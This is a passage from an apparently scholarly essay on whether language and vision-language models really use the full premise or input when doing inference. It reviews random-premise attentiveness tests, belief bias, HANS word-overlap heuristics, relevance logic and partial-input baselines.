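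Elazar and colleagues found that RoBERTa-base changed 73.4% of its answers on MNLI when given a random premise, and they describe models trained on MNLI as inattentive. Srikanth and Rudinger's RoBERTa model of the same size averaged 73% on the edited SNLI examples, and they emphasized that it mostly used the premise. A random premise is a far bigger change than a careful edit, so 73% is a worse result on the random-premise test. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because Elazar and colleagues summarize the earlier conclusion as "no reliance" on artifacts, while Srikanth and Rudinger wrote only that models overcome them in many cases.

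Prompts also affect how often a model changes its answers. Elazar and colleagues tested GPT-3 without special training, giving it instructions and sometimes a few worked examples. With no examples, it changed 92.9% of its answers on MNLI. This fell to 66.0% with one example of each label, 62.5% with two and 62.0% with three (another table in the paper gives 66.2% for three), while accuracy rose from 53.7% to 77.4%. On RTE, however, it changed nearly all its answers no matter how many examples it got.

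Nobody knows exactly why this happened. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorized MNLI's labels during training, which would help it on the original pairs but not on the swapped ones. But it would have had the same memory without demonstrations, so memorization can't fully explain the result. A model that tends to answer "neutral" does better on this test, and the demonstrations may have weakened that tendency. If so, this was probably only part of the cause, because making half of the demonstrations neutral raised the score to only 69.3%.

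The same method works for questions about pictures. BLIP, a vision-language model, changed 65.1% of its answers when the picture was swapped and 89.6% when the question was. The paper concludes that the model is more attentive to images than to text, but the larger effect of swapping the question suggests the opposite.

A model with a high score could still be ignoring the premise on the pairs it first called neutral, because the test skips all of those pairs. It could also pass by matching words, since random sentences have few words in common.

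### When the model already has an opinion

A large language model may neglect a premise because of artifacts in a dataset, or because it already has an answer to whether the hypothesis is true from its training data. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether these existing answers affect a model's judgments about whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. They first showed models from Meta, OpenAI and Google each hypothesis on its own and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. Here, a model "believes" a hypothesis if it answers "true."

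They used pairs of sentences that mention the same two things and differ only in how they relate them. For example, the premise "George Bush was the governor of Texas" entails the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas." To make a random premise, they kept the names and replaced the relation, so the premise might become "George Bush resided in Texas." This no longer entails the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is true.

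With random premises, all three models wrongly answered "entailment" about twice as often when they believed the hypothesis (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). The full figures for GPT-3.5 show how often it answered "entailment" in each case:

| Premise | Hypothesis believed | Hypothesis not believed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.6% | 63.6% |
| Random | 41.3% | 18.8% |

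McKenna and colleagues checked the random premises by hand and found that 9.6% of them happened to entail the hypothesis, so some of the "entailment" answers in the bottom row are correct. These accidental entailments are too few to explain a rate of 41.3%, unless they were heavily concentrated among the believed hypotheses.

Replacing the premise cut GPT-3.5's share of "entailment" answers by 36 points for believed hypotheses and by 45 for the others. Both drops are larger than the difference belief made in either row of the table. This is less extreme than the paper's abstract, which describes models as making this error "regardless of the premise." GPT-3.5 used both the premise and its prior judgment of the hypothesis. A yes-or-no verdict on whether it "uses the premise" would miss this, as would a test that only checked whether random premises changed its answers.

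Belief can still make a model do little better than guessing when it conflicts with the correct label. For example, "Apple bought Samsung" entails "Apple owns Samsung," even though no model believes that Apple owns Samsung. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, McKenna and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when its belief agreed with the correct label and 10.8 when it didn't. Telling it to ignore whether the statements were true barely helped. When given random premises, it still answered "entailment" for 39.0% of the hypotheses it believed and 17.6% of those it didn't.

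Later models had the same problem. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama3-70B on the same dataset, this time without demonstrations. Both scored above 80 where belief and label agreed and almost exactly 0 where they disagreed. Liu and colleagues then had the models rewrite each premise with new names that made it true. For example, the question of whether lions eat hay, given that lions are fed on hay, can be asked about horses instead. The model's belief about the new hypothesis then tends to point toward the right answer. Averaging over several such rewrites raised the scores on the pairs where belief and label disagreed to 10 and 24, which is still poor.

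*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) found the same pull in logic problems. It tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on six sets of reasoning problems. The prompts told the models to reason step by step, use only the premises and ignore whether the statements were factually correct. On average, the models got 72% right when the conclusion fitted common knowledge and 58% when it conflicted with it. Negation widened this gap, but longer chains of reasoning did not. The gap was small for simple "if A, then B" arguments and over 30 points for some that required ruling something out.

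Joishy and colleagues changed the prompt to ask each model whether the conclusion was believable before asking whether it followed, and the average gap fell from 14 points to 7. They take this as a sign that the models can do the logic but have trouble setting their knowledge aside. Whatever the explanation, how far a model appears to rely on the premises depends partly on the prompt.

Whether writing out the reasoning helps seems to depend on the model. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models prompted to reason step by step often reach the same biased answer and construct an argument for it. One accepted the true conclusion that no birds are cows, although the premises did not support it. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise a conclusion when new evidence goes against it, and found significant confirmation bias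 in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. The bias shrank when Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, used its extended thinking mode. Researchers now also measure the bias itself. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a recent syllogism competition that scored entries on both accuracy and how much the content swayed their answers.

### Changing one detail at a time

Two studies from 2026 use more precise changes. In the first, *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open vision-language models, which are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. One of their benchmarks, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The models' accuracy fell from 94% to 98% with the pictures to 50% to 57% without them, about what guessing would give, so by this test they clearly use the pictures.

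It is less clear what the models use in the image. In two of the models, Lan and colleagues randomly dropped 75% of the image tokens, the pieces a model divides a picture into, and accuracy fell by only about 3%. By that stage the model has already mixed information between the pieces, so dropping them removes less information than it seems to. But blacking out three quarters of the picture itself still left accuracy at 76% to 81%.

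They then took pictures that did contain the object and used an image editor to replace it with something unrelated, so the correct answer was always "no." Six models still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time, compared with at least 93% before the change. A few of these answers may have been reasonable if the editor left traces of the object behind. But in most cases, the rest of the scene seems to have been enough to prompt a "yes," as when a baseball game suggests a glove.

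Even when an answer stayed the same, something often changed underneath. Lan and colleagues measured each model's preference for "yes" as

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no),

and found that it fell when they hid or replaced the object, often without falling far enough to change the answer. Counting changed answers, as the attentiveness test does, can therefore miss some of a model's sensitivity to its input.

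Deleting an image is a poor way to test what a model does with an uninformative one. In the same study, with "unknown" added as a possible answer, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of pictures covered in heavy noise, but never when there was no picture at all.

The second study changes something that shouldn't matter. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines language models acting as judges, which read the record of an AI agent's work to find the step where it went wrong. The judge ought to compare each step with the others. In one benchmark of 311 records, the errors were inserted artificially, in a way that made the agent's written reasoning stop right after the faulty step in 310 records. A judge could therefore find nearly every error by picking the last step with any reasoning, without reading what the reasoning said.

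Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found 56% to 59% of the errors. Two small open models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the benchmark's own labels found almost all of them. To see which judges relied on the cue, Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning from the error to the end of the record, leaving the error where it was. The fine-tuned judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 4 and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9.

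Xu and Gao also checked whether the answers followed the cue to its new place:

follow rate = (answers that move to the cue's new place) ÷ (answers that were at its old place).

The follow rate was 0 out of 361 for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. It was also low for the fine-tuned judges, at no more than 8.4%, even though they clearly depended on the cue. Their wrong answers fell after the error, mostly toward the end but seldom on the exact last step. The follow rate alone, without the drop in accuracy, would have made them look almost as sound as the others.

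Xu and Gao also tested one of the fine-tuned judges, Qwen3-8B, before fine-tuning. The added reasoning lowered its score by 4.5 points then and by 31 to 36 points afterward. The model's design was the same both times, so the difference came from what it had learned from the benchmark's labels. For GPT-3 on MNLI, a few demonstrations in the prompt made a large difference without any retraining. Whether a model uses its full input therefore depends on the model, its training data and the prompt, and a result for one combination is weak evidence about another.

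## Must genuine inference use the full input?

If a model ignores the premise, it seems obvious that it isn't inferring anything from it. But the claim that inference requires the full input can mean several things, and some of them are false. Here are four versions, from strongest to weakest:

- All parts: if a model infers an answer, the answer depends on every part of the example.
- Relevant parts: the answer depends on every part that bears on it.
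- Sensitivity: if a relevant part had been different, the model would have changed its answer.
- Ability: the model can adjust its answers in this way over a suitable range of examples, though it may not do so every time.

Srikanth and Rudinger make claims close to both ends of this list in the same paper. They say that learning to use "all parts of an example's input" is essential to true reasoning, but they conclude only that models "can leverage this context quite effectively," which is a claim about ability.

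### Sentences that a good reasoner ignores

Genuine inference doesn't require an answer to depend on every part of the input. Suppose a premise reads, "Two dogs are running through a field. The photographer had soup for lunch." The first sentence alone entails that there are animals outdoors. A careful reader has to read the second sentence to know that it is irrelevant, but her answer doesn't depend on it.

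A model is reasoning worse if irrelevant text affects its answers. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added useless text to the problems in 11 benchmarks. With a random document in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 84.4% to 72.0%. DeepSeek-R1's score on problems from a 2025 math competition fell from 76.0% to 41.4% when the added text resembled the question. Models have improved since, but the same standard applies. *DERELAB* describes an ideal reasoner as one who revises a conclusion exactly when new evidence bears on it. Some of its problems use a family tree of made-up categories, where an exception on one branch should not change a conclusion about something on a neighboring branch.

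One could fairly exclude the soup from the full input because the answer was not meant to depend on it, but this changes the requirement from using "every part" to using "every relevant part." That change also doesn't help when the whole premise, or the whole hypothesis, makes no difference.

### Hypotheses that are always true and premises that never are

Logicians often define entailment using possible worlds. In the version given by *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a text entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where all the sentences of the text are true. This definition has two odd consequences.

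If a hypothesis is true in every possible world, every premise entails it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic* gives an example in which the premise is that the moon is made of green cheese and the hypothesis is that either it is raining in Ecuador or it is not. Anyone who understands the hypothesis can correctly answer "entailment" without reading the premise.

A premise that contradicts itself is true in no possible world, so there is no world where it is true and the hypothesis is false. It therefore entails every hypothesis, and a reasoner who notices the contradiction doesn't need to read the hypothesis. The philosopher C. I. Lewis defended this result with a short argument. Suppose the premise is that the dog is asleep and not asleep.

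1. The dog is asleep. (This is half of the premise.)
2. So the dog is asleep or the moon is made of green cheese. (Adding an "or" to a true statement keeps it true.)
3. The dog is not asleep. (This is the other half.)
4. So the moon is made of green cheese. (This follows from 2 and 3 by elimination.)

Relevance logicians want to rule out both results. They require the premises and conclusion of a valid inference to share at least one basic statement. The premise about the moon shares none with the conclusion about the weather in Ecuador, so that inference is invalid. "It is raining in Ecuador" shares a statement with "either it is raining in Ecuador or it is not," and the second still follows from the first. So in relevance logic, a reasoner has to check the premise even when the hypothesis is bound to be true.

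To escape Lewis's argument, most relevance logicians reject step 4. It makes little sense to eliminate "the dog is asleep" when the premise also asserts that it is. The drawback is that people reason by elimination all the time, for example when they conclude that their keys are in the bag because they are not in the jacket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the rejection one of the most controversial aspects of relevance logic. Neil Tennant's Core Logic keeps all of these steps but restricts how a reasoner may chain them.

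Ordinary NLI doesn't follow either kind of logic closely. Its annotators go by what a typical reader would infer, and nobody would infer anything about the moon from a confused sentence about a dog. Classical logic would also make the labels useless for contradictory premises, because such a premise entails both a hypothesis and its denial, so "entailment" and "contradiction" would be equally correct. Contradictory premises are therefore a serious counterexample only for tests whose answers come from classical logic.

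Hypotheses that are always true are harder to dismiss. NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), the guidelines for a competition run by the US standards agency, says that a text entails a hypothesis only if the text and background knowledge together entail it and background knowledge alone does not. By this rule, the text about the moon does not entail the hypothesis about Ecuador, because readers already know the hypothesis is true. But the reasoner still doesn't need the text, because she can answer "no entailment" after reading only the hypothesis.

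### More evidence than the answer needs

The relevant-parts version holds in these cases, since the premise about the moon isn't relevant. It fails when an example contains more relevant evidence than the answer needs. The NIST guidelines list five sentences from 2005 news reports that each entail the hypothesis "Lance Armstrong is a Tour de France winner." If a premise contained two of them, a reader could infer the hypothesis from the first without using the second, although both are relevant.

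In some NLI datasets, part of the premise is often enough to support a valid inference. In the MPE dataset, which Poliak and colleagues included in their survey, each premise consists of four captions of the same photo. If two of the captions mention a man smoking, either one is enough to infer that there is a man.

Even relevance logicians, who care more than most about whether a reasoner uses the premises, do not require her to use all of them. In one of their proof systems, each assumption gets a number, and each later line carries the numbers of the assumptions behind it. Suppose the assumptions are:

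1. The dog is barking.
2. Somebody is at the door.
3. If the dog is barking, somebody is at the door.

A reasoner can derive "somebody is at the door" from assumptions 1 and 3, and that line carries the numbers 1 and 3. It doesn't carry the number 2, although assumption 2 states the conclusion outright. The proof is still valid, and assumption 2 isn't one of its premises.

Jiang and Zhai (2026) give a more extreme example in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave models lists of sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob" that together put up to 1,024 people in a line, and asked whether one person was in front of another. The obvious method is to follow the chain through every sentence. But the question is always about the two people at the ends. If Amy is one of them, a reader who knows this can find the one sentence about her, see that she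 is in front of somebody, and conclude that she is first in line.

Whether this is inference or a shortcut depends on how the reader knows about the ends. If somebody told her, the answer follows from that fact and one sentence. A model that has only picked up a pattern in the dataset will give the same answer even after somebody reverses a sentence in the middle of the chain and the answer no longer follows.

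### Backup knowledge

The sensitivity version also fails as stated, because changing one of two sentences about Armstrong should not change the answer. The obvious repair is to count only changes that alter the correct answer, as Srikanth and Rudinger's edits did. But background knowledge is a problem even for the repaired version.

Poliak and colleagues allowed for background knowledge, such as a biologist's knowledge of chromosomes. Recalling a fact is different from inferring it from a text, so a biologist who answers from memory is not a counterexample to the claim that genuine inference must use the full input. But suppose she reads a premise that gives the number of chromosomes in a human cell and works out from it that humans have 23 pairs. If the premise had been about something else, she would have wrongly answered "entailment" from memory. Changing the premise would not have changed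 her answer, but she still inferred it from the premise she read, without relying on her memory of the fact.

Some of GPT-3.5's answers in McKenna and colleagues' experiment could have been like this. The researchers argue that an ideal model would never answer "entailment" when given a random premise, and most of GPT-3.5's "entailment" answers to random premises were mistakes. But a mistake about the random premise doesn't establish how the model reached its answer to the original one.

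Ordinary slips cause the same problem. Someone who works out 12 × 13 correctly and then gets 17 × 18 wrong has still worked out the first answer.

### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Background knowledge can also help a model reason about a part of the input it hasn't seen. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave models only the options from multiple-choice questions. Rudinger also co-wrote the two papers that describe using the full input as a necessary condition.

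They tested 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. ARC covers school science, MMLU covers 57 college subjects, and SuperGPQA is at graduate level. The models answered with and without the question, either directly or after reasoning in writing. The prompt told them to use "any strategy necessary."

All 12 models scored well above chance without the question. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing would give about 25%. Reasoning helped more often when the models could see the question. Across the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, it raised accuracy in 15 without the question and in 27 with it, according to the paper's introduction. The results section gives 25 instead of 27 and describes the gains as significant, so the other two may not have been statistically significant. On SuperGPQA, a few models that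 answered directly did about as well without the question as with it, but reasoning widened the gap.

Balepur and colleagues then read 180 pieces of written reasoning from three of the models to see how they chose answers to ARC questions without seeing the questions. Some of the reasoning relied on cues unrelated to science. In one case, a model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked a car engine over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, but its reason was that only the engine didn't belong in a kitchen. The question was which of them best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a kitchen item, the model leaned toward the glass bottle.

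More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns in the options or tried to infer the question. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum, one model considered "Which of the following is metal?" but chose trees because it judged a question about renewable resources more likely.

When a model guessed what an ARC question was and then chose the right answer, its guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time. When it chose a wrong answer, its guess matched 9% of the time. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

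These figures suggest that working out the question helped, but they don't prove it. A model might choose "trees" for some other reason and then think of a question to fit, and that question would be more likely to match the real one if "trees" was the right answer. Trying to guess the question also did not by itself make a correct answer more likely on either benchmark.

The models may also have seen the questions during training. Balepur and colleagues cannot rule this out. None of the guesses matched the original word for word, but a model could still remember a question loosely. An earlier study of four models, *Artifacts or Abduction* by Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, found no evidence that memorization alone explained this kind of success, though it could still have contributed. Although the written reasoning passed several checks for consistency, it may not show what produced the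 answers, so Balepur and colleagues treat it only as "soft evidence."

They conclude that success without the full input isn't always a flaw. But *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that reasoning models are especially good at using the answer options, which may make them look better at reasoning than they would without options.

If the written reasoning is accurate, the model that chose trees was reasoning, but about what a test writer had probably asked. The benchmark is supposed to measure whether a model can get from a question to its answer, and no model can do that without the question. So the study doesn't refute the necessity claim, but it does show that a model can reason without making the intended inference.

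### What a failed test refutes

A model can meet the ability version even if it ignores distractions, stops at the first sentence that settles the answer, has backup knowledge and sometimes makes mistakes. It only has to adjust its answers to the premise reasonably often, over a range of examples where the correct answer depends on the premise. It makes sense to require this, since a model that reaches an answer because a text supports it is guided by the text's content. If its answers never varied with that content, even where they should, it would be hard to see how the text was guiding them.

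The difficulty is deciding what range is suitable and how much failure to allow. Jiang and Zhai set a very strict standard. They present each problem in several equivalent wordings, such as "Bob is behind Amy" for "Amy is in front of Bob." Let Cₖ be 1 if the model answers wording k correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Their condition for a single problem is

C₀ = C₁ = … = C_K = 1,

and a model must meet it on every problem of the same kind, whatever its length. No finite test can show that a model meets this condition, but one wrong answer shows that it doesn't. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original problems correctly, but got both the original and the reworded version right in only 56.8% of pairs.

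OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did much better when it reasoned at length. On lines of up to 1,024 people, it averaged more than 99% on both wordings. In a separate test with 2,048 people, where the presentation also differed in other ways, it scored 94.0% on the original wording and 65.0% on the other. It therefore fails the condition, but almost anyone who had to keep track of 2,047 sentences would fail it too. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.4 does not apply the rule reliably at every length, but little evidence that it did not infer its answers about shorter lines.

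The range of test examples should therefore match the claim. To test whether a model infers its answers on SNLI, researchers need edited captions like SNLI's, and examples about long lines of people would be of little use. They should also choose the range before running the test. Otherwise, a model's defenders could exclude every type of example it fails. Srikanth and Rudinger, for example, included neutral examples edited into entailments in their range, so the model's poor score on those should count despite its good average across their SNLI edits.

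A single answer that stays the same when it should change is only weak evidence that a model isn't inferring from the premise, because the model may have made a mistake or had other knowledge to fall back on. If it keeps its old answers on most of a fair set of edits, however, it probably isn't inferring its answers to such examples from the premise, at least with that prompt. It may still be reasoning from something else, such as the answer options, or be able to use the premise when prompted differently.

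Even widespread failure can have causes other than a lack of inference. Jiang and Zhai point out that their test can't distinguish a model that fails to draw the conclusion from one that fails to find the right sentence or has trouble with the wording. When they changed "in front of" and "behind" to "left" and "right," GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions of the problems fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" 78% of the time, although "yes" was correct for only half the questions. That bias would lower its score even if it had worked out the order correctly.

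## Why is using the full input not enough?

Systems that use both texts and still infer nothing are easy to build, and training sometimes produces something close to one by accident.

### Labels in code

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built one on purpose. They took SNLI pairs and added a meaningless code word to each sentence, so a pair might read "A Animals are running" and "B Animals are outdoors." The premise gets A, C or E, and the hypothesis gets B, D or F. Each of the nine combinations stands for a label:

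| Premise word | With B | With D | With F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and every column, so A alone gives no information about the label. A and B together determine that it is "entailment."

Information theory puts numbers on this. If the nine combinations are equally common, so are the three labels, and the uncertainty about the label is

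H(label) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

If only the premise word is known, the three labels are still equally likely. The uncertainty is still log₂ 3, so the premise word provides log₂ 3 − log₂ 3 = 0 bits about the label. The same is true of the hypothesis word alone. Knowing both words determines the label and leaves no uncertainty, so the pair provides log₂ 3 − 0, or about 1.58 bits.

If the dataset consists only of the nine combinations, a model that sees one side can only guess, while a model that sees both can get every example right. (With the SNLI sentences still attached, a hypothesis-only model could get its usual 70% or so from their wording, but the code words would not help it.) Feng and colleagues also made a cruder dataset, in which the premise is simply the name of the label. A hypothesis-only baseline fails on that one too, but a premise-only baseline reveals that the premise gives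 away the label, whereas neither baseline can detect the code.

A model that has learned the table needs both texts every time, but it would give the same answers whatever the sentences after the code words said. It would also score fairly well on the random-premise test. If the replacement premises carry the three code words equally often, the code word and the answer both change two times in three. The model's attentiveness score would then be about 67%, within the range of 64% to 82% for most of the models trained on MNLI.

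A test of input use shows only that the answer changed when the text did, so a model can pass it by responding only to the code words. One could fairly object that such a model isn't using the sentences in the intended sense, because a code word isn't part of a sentence's meaning. But ordinary words can play the same role as the code words.

### One noun from the premise

To look for such patterns in real data, Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. The same kind of model reached 88.3% with the whole premise, so the single noun provided about a quarter of the whole premise's benefit. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had gotten wrong, which the researchers classed as "hard" in their split.

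In one of these examples, the premise describes a young boy hanging on a pole and smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." The correct label is "contradiction," but the model answered "entailment" when given only the hypothesis. The researchers looked up the training examples that the model represented most similarly and found captions of crying boys paired with hypotheses that a boy is crying. When the word "camera" was added to the input, the model switched to "contradiction," and the nearest examples were mostly captions of children smiling at cameras, paired with hypotheses that the children are crying.

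The model has learned that people who appear in a caption with a camera are usually smiling at it, but the word "camera" doesn't contradict "the young boy is crying." This pattern links a word in the premise to a word in the hypothesis, so a hypothesis-only baseline can't find it.

Feng and colleagues treat the extra noun as useless to a human reader, which seems too strong. In their other example, the last noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. A reader who knew only that the caption mentioned a boy and a train might reasonably think of a toy train. Some of the 4.5 points may therefore come from sensible guesses. Like other partial-input results, this one is about SNLI, not about models trained on whole premises.

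A dataset can pass a partial-input check and still be easy to cheat on. SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, uses wrong answers selected to fool a collection of partial-input and other simple classifiers, yet BERT solved it easily from the full input. Feng and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the other ways to cheat. They point out that anyone who could write down every necessary test would already have a set of rules that does the task.

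### The word-overlap rule

One rule that needs both the premise and the hypothesis is simple enough for almost any model to learn: if all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, answer "entailment." In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models were using this rule or a narrower version of it, and they built a dataset called HANS to test this.

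| Rule | A premise entails... | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" |

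When they apply, all three rules are usually right on MNLI. Its training set has 2,158 entailed pairs with complete word overlap and only 261 that are not entailed, so the first rule is right 89% of the time. The other two are right about 95% of the time. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care." A model could handle those by learning a second crude rule about negation instead of giving up the first.

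HANS has 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. McCoy and colleagues chose the vocabulary so that either person in a sentence could plausibly have done the thing described, so a model can't do well by ruling out implausible events, such as a book reading a student.

Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, got nearly every entailed pair right but did far worse than guessing on non-entailed pairs, mostly scoring below 10%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, and 39% on pairs where the premise joins two people with "and" ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor").

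The 0% comes from one training run, and some of the hundred later copies of BERT did much better on such swaps. But BERT's errors were mostly on non-entailed pairs, which is hard to explain without something like the overlap rule. Online workers also found HANS difficult, averaging 76%, but they did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%).

BERT probably had enough grammatical information to do better. Other work had found that it could identify which noun a verb should agree with, which requires some representation of the subject. McCoy and colleagues think BERT didn't use this information for inference because training on MNLI didn't require it to. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS. When they left some of the templates out of the added pairs, the results on those templates were mixed. BERT scored 0% on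 passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis, probably because it had learned a new shortcut from being shown only passives that don't.

### Do newer models still match words?

In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT trained on MNLI in the usual way still scored only 9.5% on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs, despite scoring 84.6% on MNLI. A method for finding and discouraging shortcuts raised the HANS score to 54%, but results varied widely between training runs. Small language models can struggle too. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3% on HANS, where guessing would give 50%.

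Larger models do much better, though it depends on the prompt. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, gave eight language models pairs from HANS, first with instructions only and then with three worked examples from MNLI. These are some of their results for pairs with complete word overlap:

| Model | Worked examples | Entailed | Not entailed | Ordinary MNLI |
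|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 96.7% | 100.0% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 96.7% | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0 | 69.5% | 83.8% | 56.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 | 93.3% | 38.7% | 61.7% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0 | 66.9% | 40.7% | 57.7% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 3 | 100.0% | 3.6% | 57.8% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 3 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 35.6% |

The simple overlap rule doesn't describe GPT-4. It describes LLaMA2-70B rather well, but only after the model had seen three examples from MNLI. ChatGLM3 fits the pattern most closely, but this doesn't show that it was matching words. A model that answered "entailment" to everything would also score 100% on the entailment examples in HANS and 0% on the rest, and it would get 33% on the balanced MNLI sample, close to ChatGLM3's 35.6%. LLaMA2-70B scored 57.8% on MNLI, so it can't have been answering "entailment" to everything.

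GPT-4 was less accurate on the narrower rules. Without worked examples, it correctly classified 73.5% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs and 80.0% of the non-entailed constituent pairs. Asking a model to explain itself doesn't always prevent the mistake. Given a sentence stating that the manager near the professor had recommended the bankers, Gemini-Pro, an early Google model, inferred that the professor had recommended them. In its step-by-step analysis, it described the two sentences as "syntactically identical."

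Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, tested GPT-4o, which scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. When they added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, the HANS score rose to 87%, but the MNLI score fell to 75%. According to Min and colleagues, the diagrams exaggerated small differences in form between sentences, so GPT-4o rejected entailment more often. That tendency happens to help on HANS, so a model can avoid the overlap rule and score higher there without replacing the rule with anything better.

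Models struggled for longer with sentences that had more complicated grammar. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on deeply nested sentences like the one in its title. A version of Claude correctly answered only 18.0% of the hardest questions about plausible sentences at a high level of nesting, but 58.8% with its reasoning mode on.

In the most recent study, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, on new pairs that none of them could have seen. For 148 of the pairs, the instructions for writing them ruled out the best-known give-aways in the hypothesis, such as negation in contradictions. The models got 93% to 98% of these right. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the models can draw the inference when no cue is available.

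They may be right, but the instructions only ruled out cues within the hypothesis. Word overlap is a relation between the two texts, and the paper itself names it as a cue the models may rely on elsewhere. Some cue may also have remained in these pairs, since the models kept between 37% and 57% of their above-chance accuracy on them after the researchers deleted every noun from both sentences. Part of that accuracy could be legitimate, because verbs and adjectives can conflict without any nouns. As the paper says of MNLI, a benchmark can't distinguish two kinds of solution that score alike on it.

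### How word matching passes the random-premise test

A model could answer "entailment" if every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise and "neutral" otherwise. The hypothesis might be "The lawyer called the judge."

| Premise | Missing words | Model's answer | Is the hypothesis entailed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Monday the lawyer called the judge. | None | Entailment | Yes |
| The dog barked. | Lawyer, called, judge | Neutral | No |
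| The judge called the lawyer. | None | Entailment | No |

The first two rows are the random-premise test, which the model passes. It would also pass on almost any other pair, so its attentiveness score would be close to 100%. The third row is a swap like those in HANS, which the model always gets wrong.

Elazar and colleagues concede that a model relying on overlap could score almost perfectly on this measure and then fail HANS. They recommend always reporting ordinary accuracy as well, which would expose the model in the table. Fewer than 1% of MNLI's training pairs have complete overlap, so that model would answer "neutral" nearly all the time and get about a third of the labels right. A trained model is harder to detect because it can use a looser version of the rule, in which more overlap makes "entailment" more likely, and recognize many contradictions from words like "nobody."

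Models can also be trained specifically to do well on the attentiveness test. Elazar and colleagues took MNLI's entailed and contradictory training pairs, gave each hypothesis a random premise, labeled the new pairs "neutral," and added them to the training data. The attentiveness of T5-large rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples stayed at 89.3%.

A model that had kept more than a quarter of its answers when given an irrelevant premise now kept almost none, but it was no better at the task. Ignoring the premise may not have hurt its accuracy on MNLI, where the label can often be guessed from the hypothesis alone. Or the model may have learned only to recognize unrelated sentences, which it could do by comparing their vocabulary. Both explanations may be true, and the two scores aren't enough to distinguish between them. With GPT-3, including pairs with irrelevant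 premises among the worked examples in the prompt raised attentiveness from 66.2% to 76.7%, but accuracy fell from 77.4% to 66.4%.

### Adding up evidence and combining it

Perhaps using both texts is too weak a requirement, and a model should also have to relate them to each other. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, found a way to measure something like this in models that take a picture and a text. They suggest that the method would also suit premises and hypotheses.

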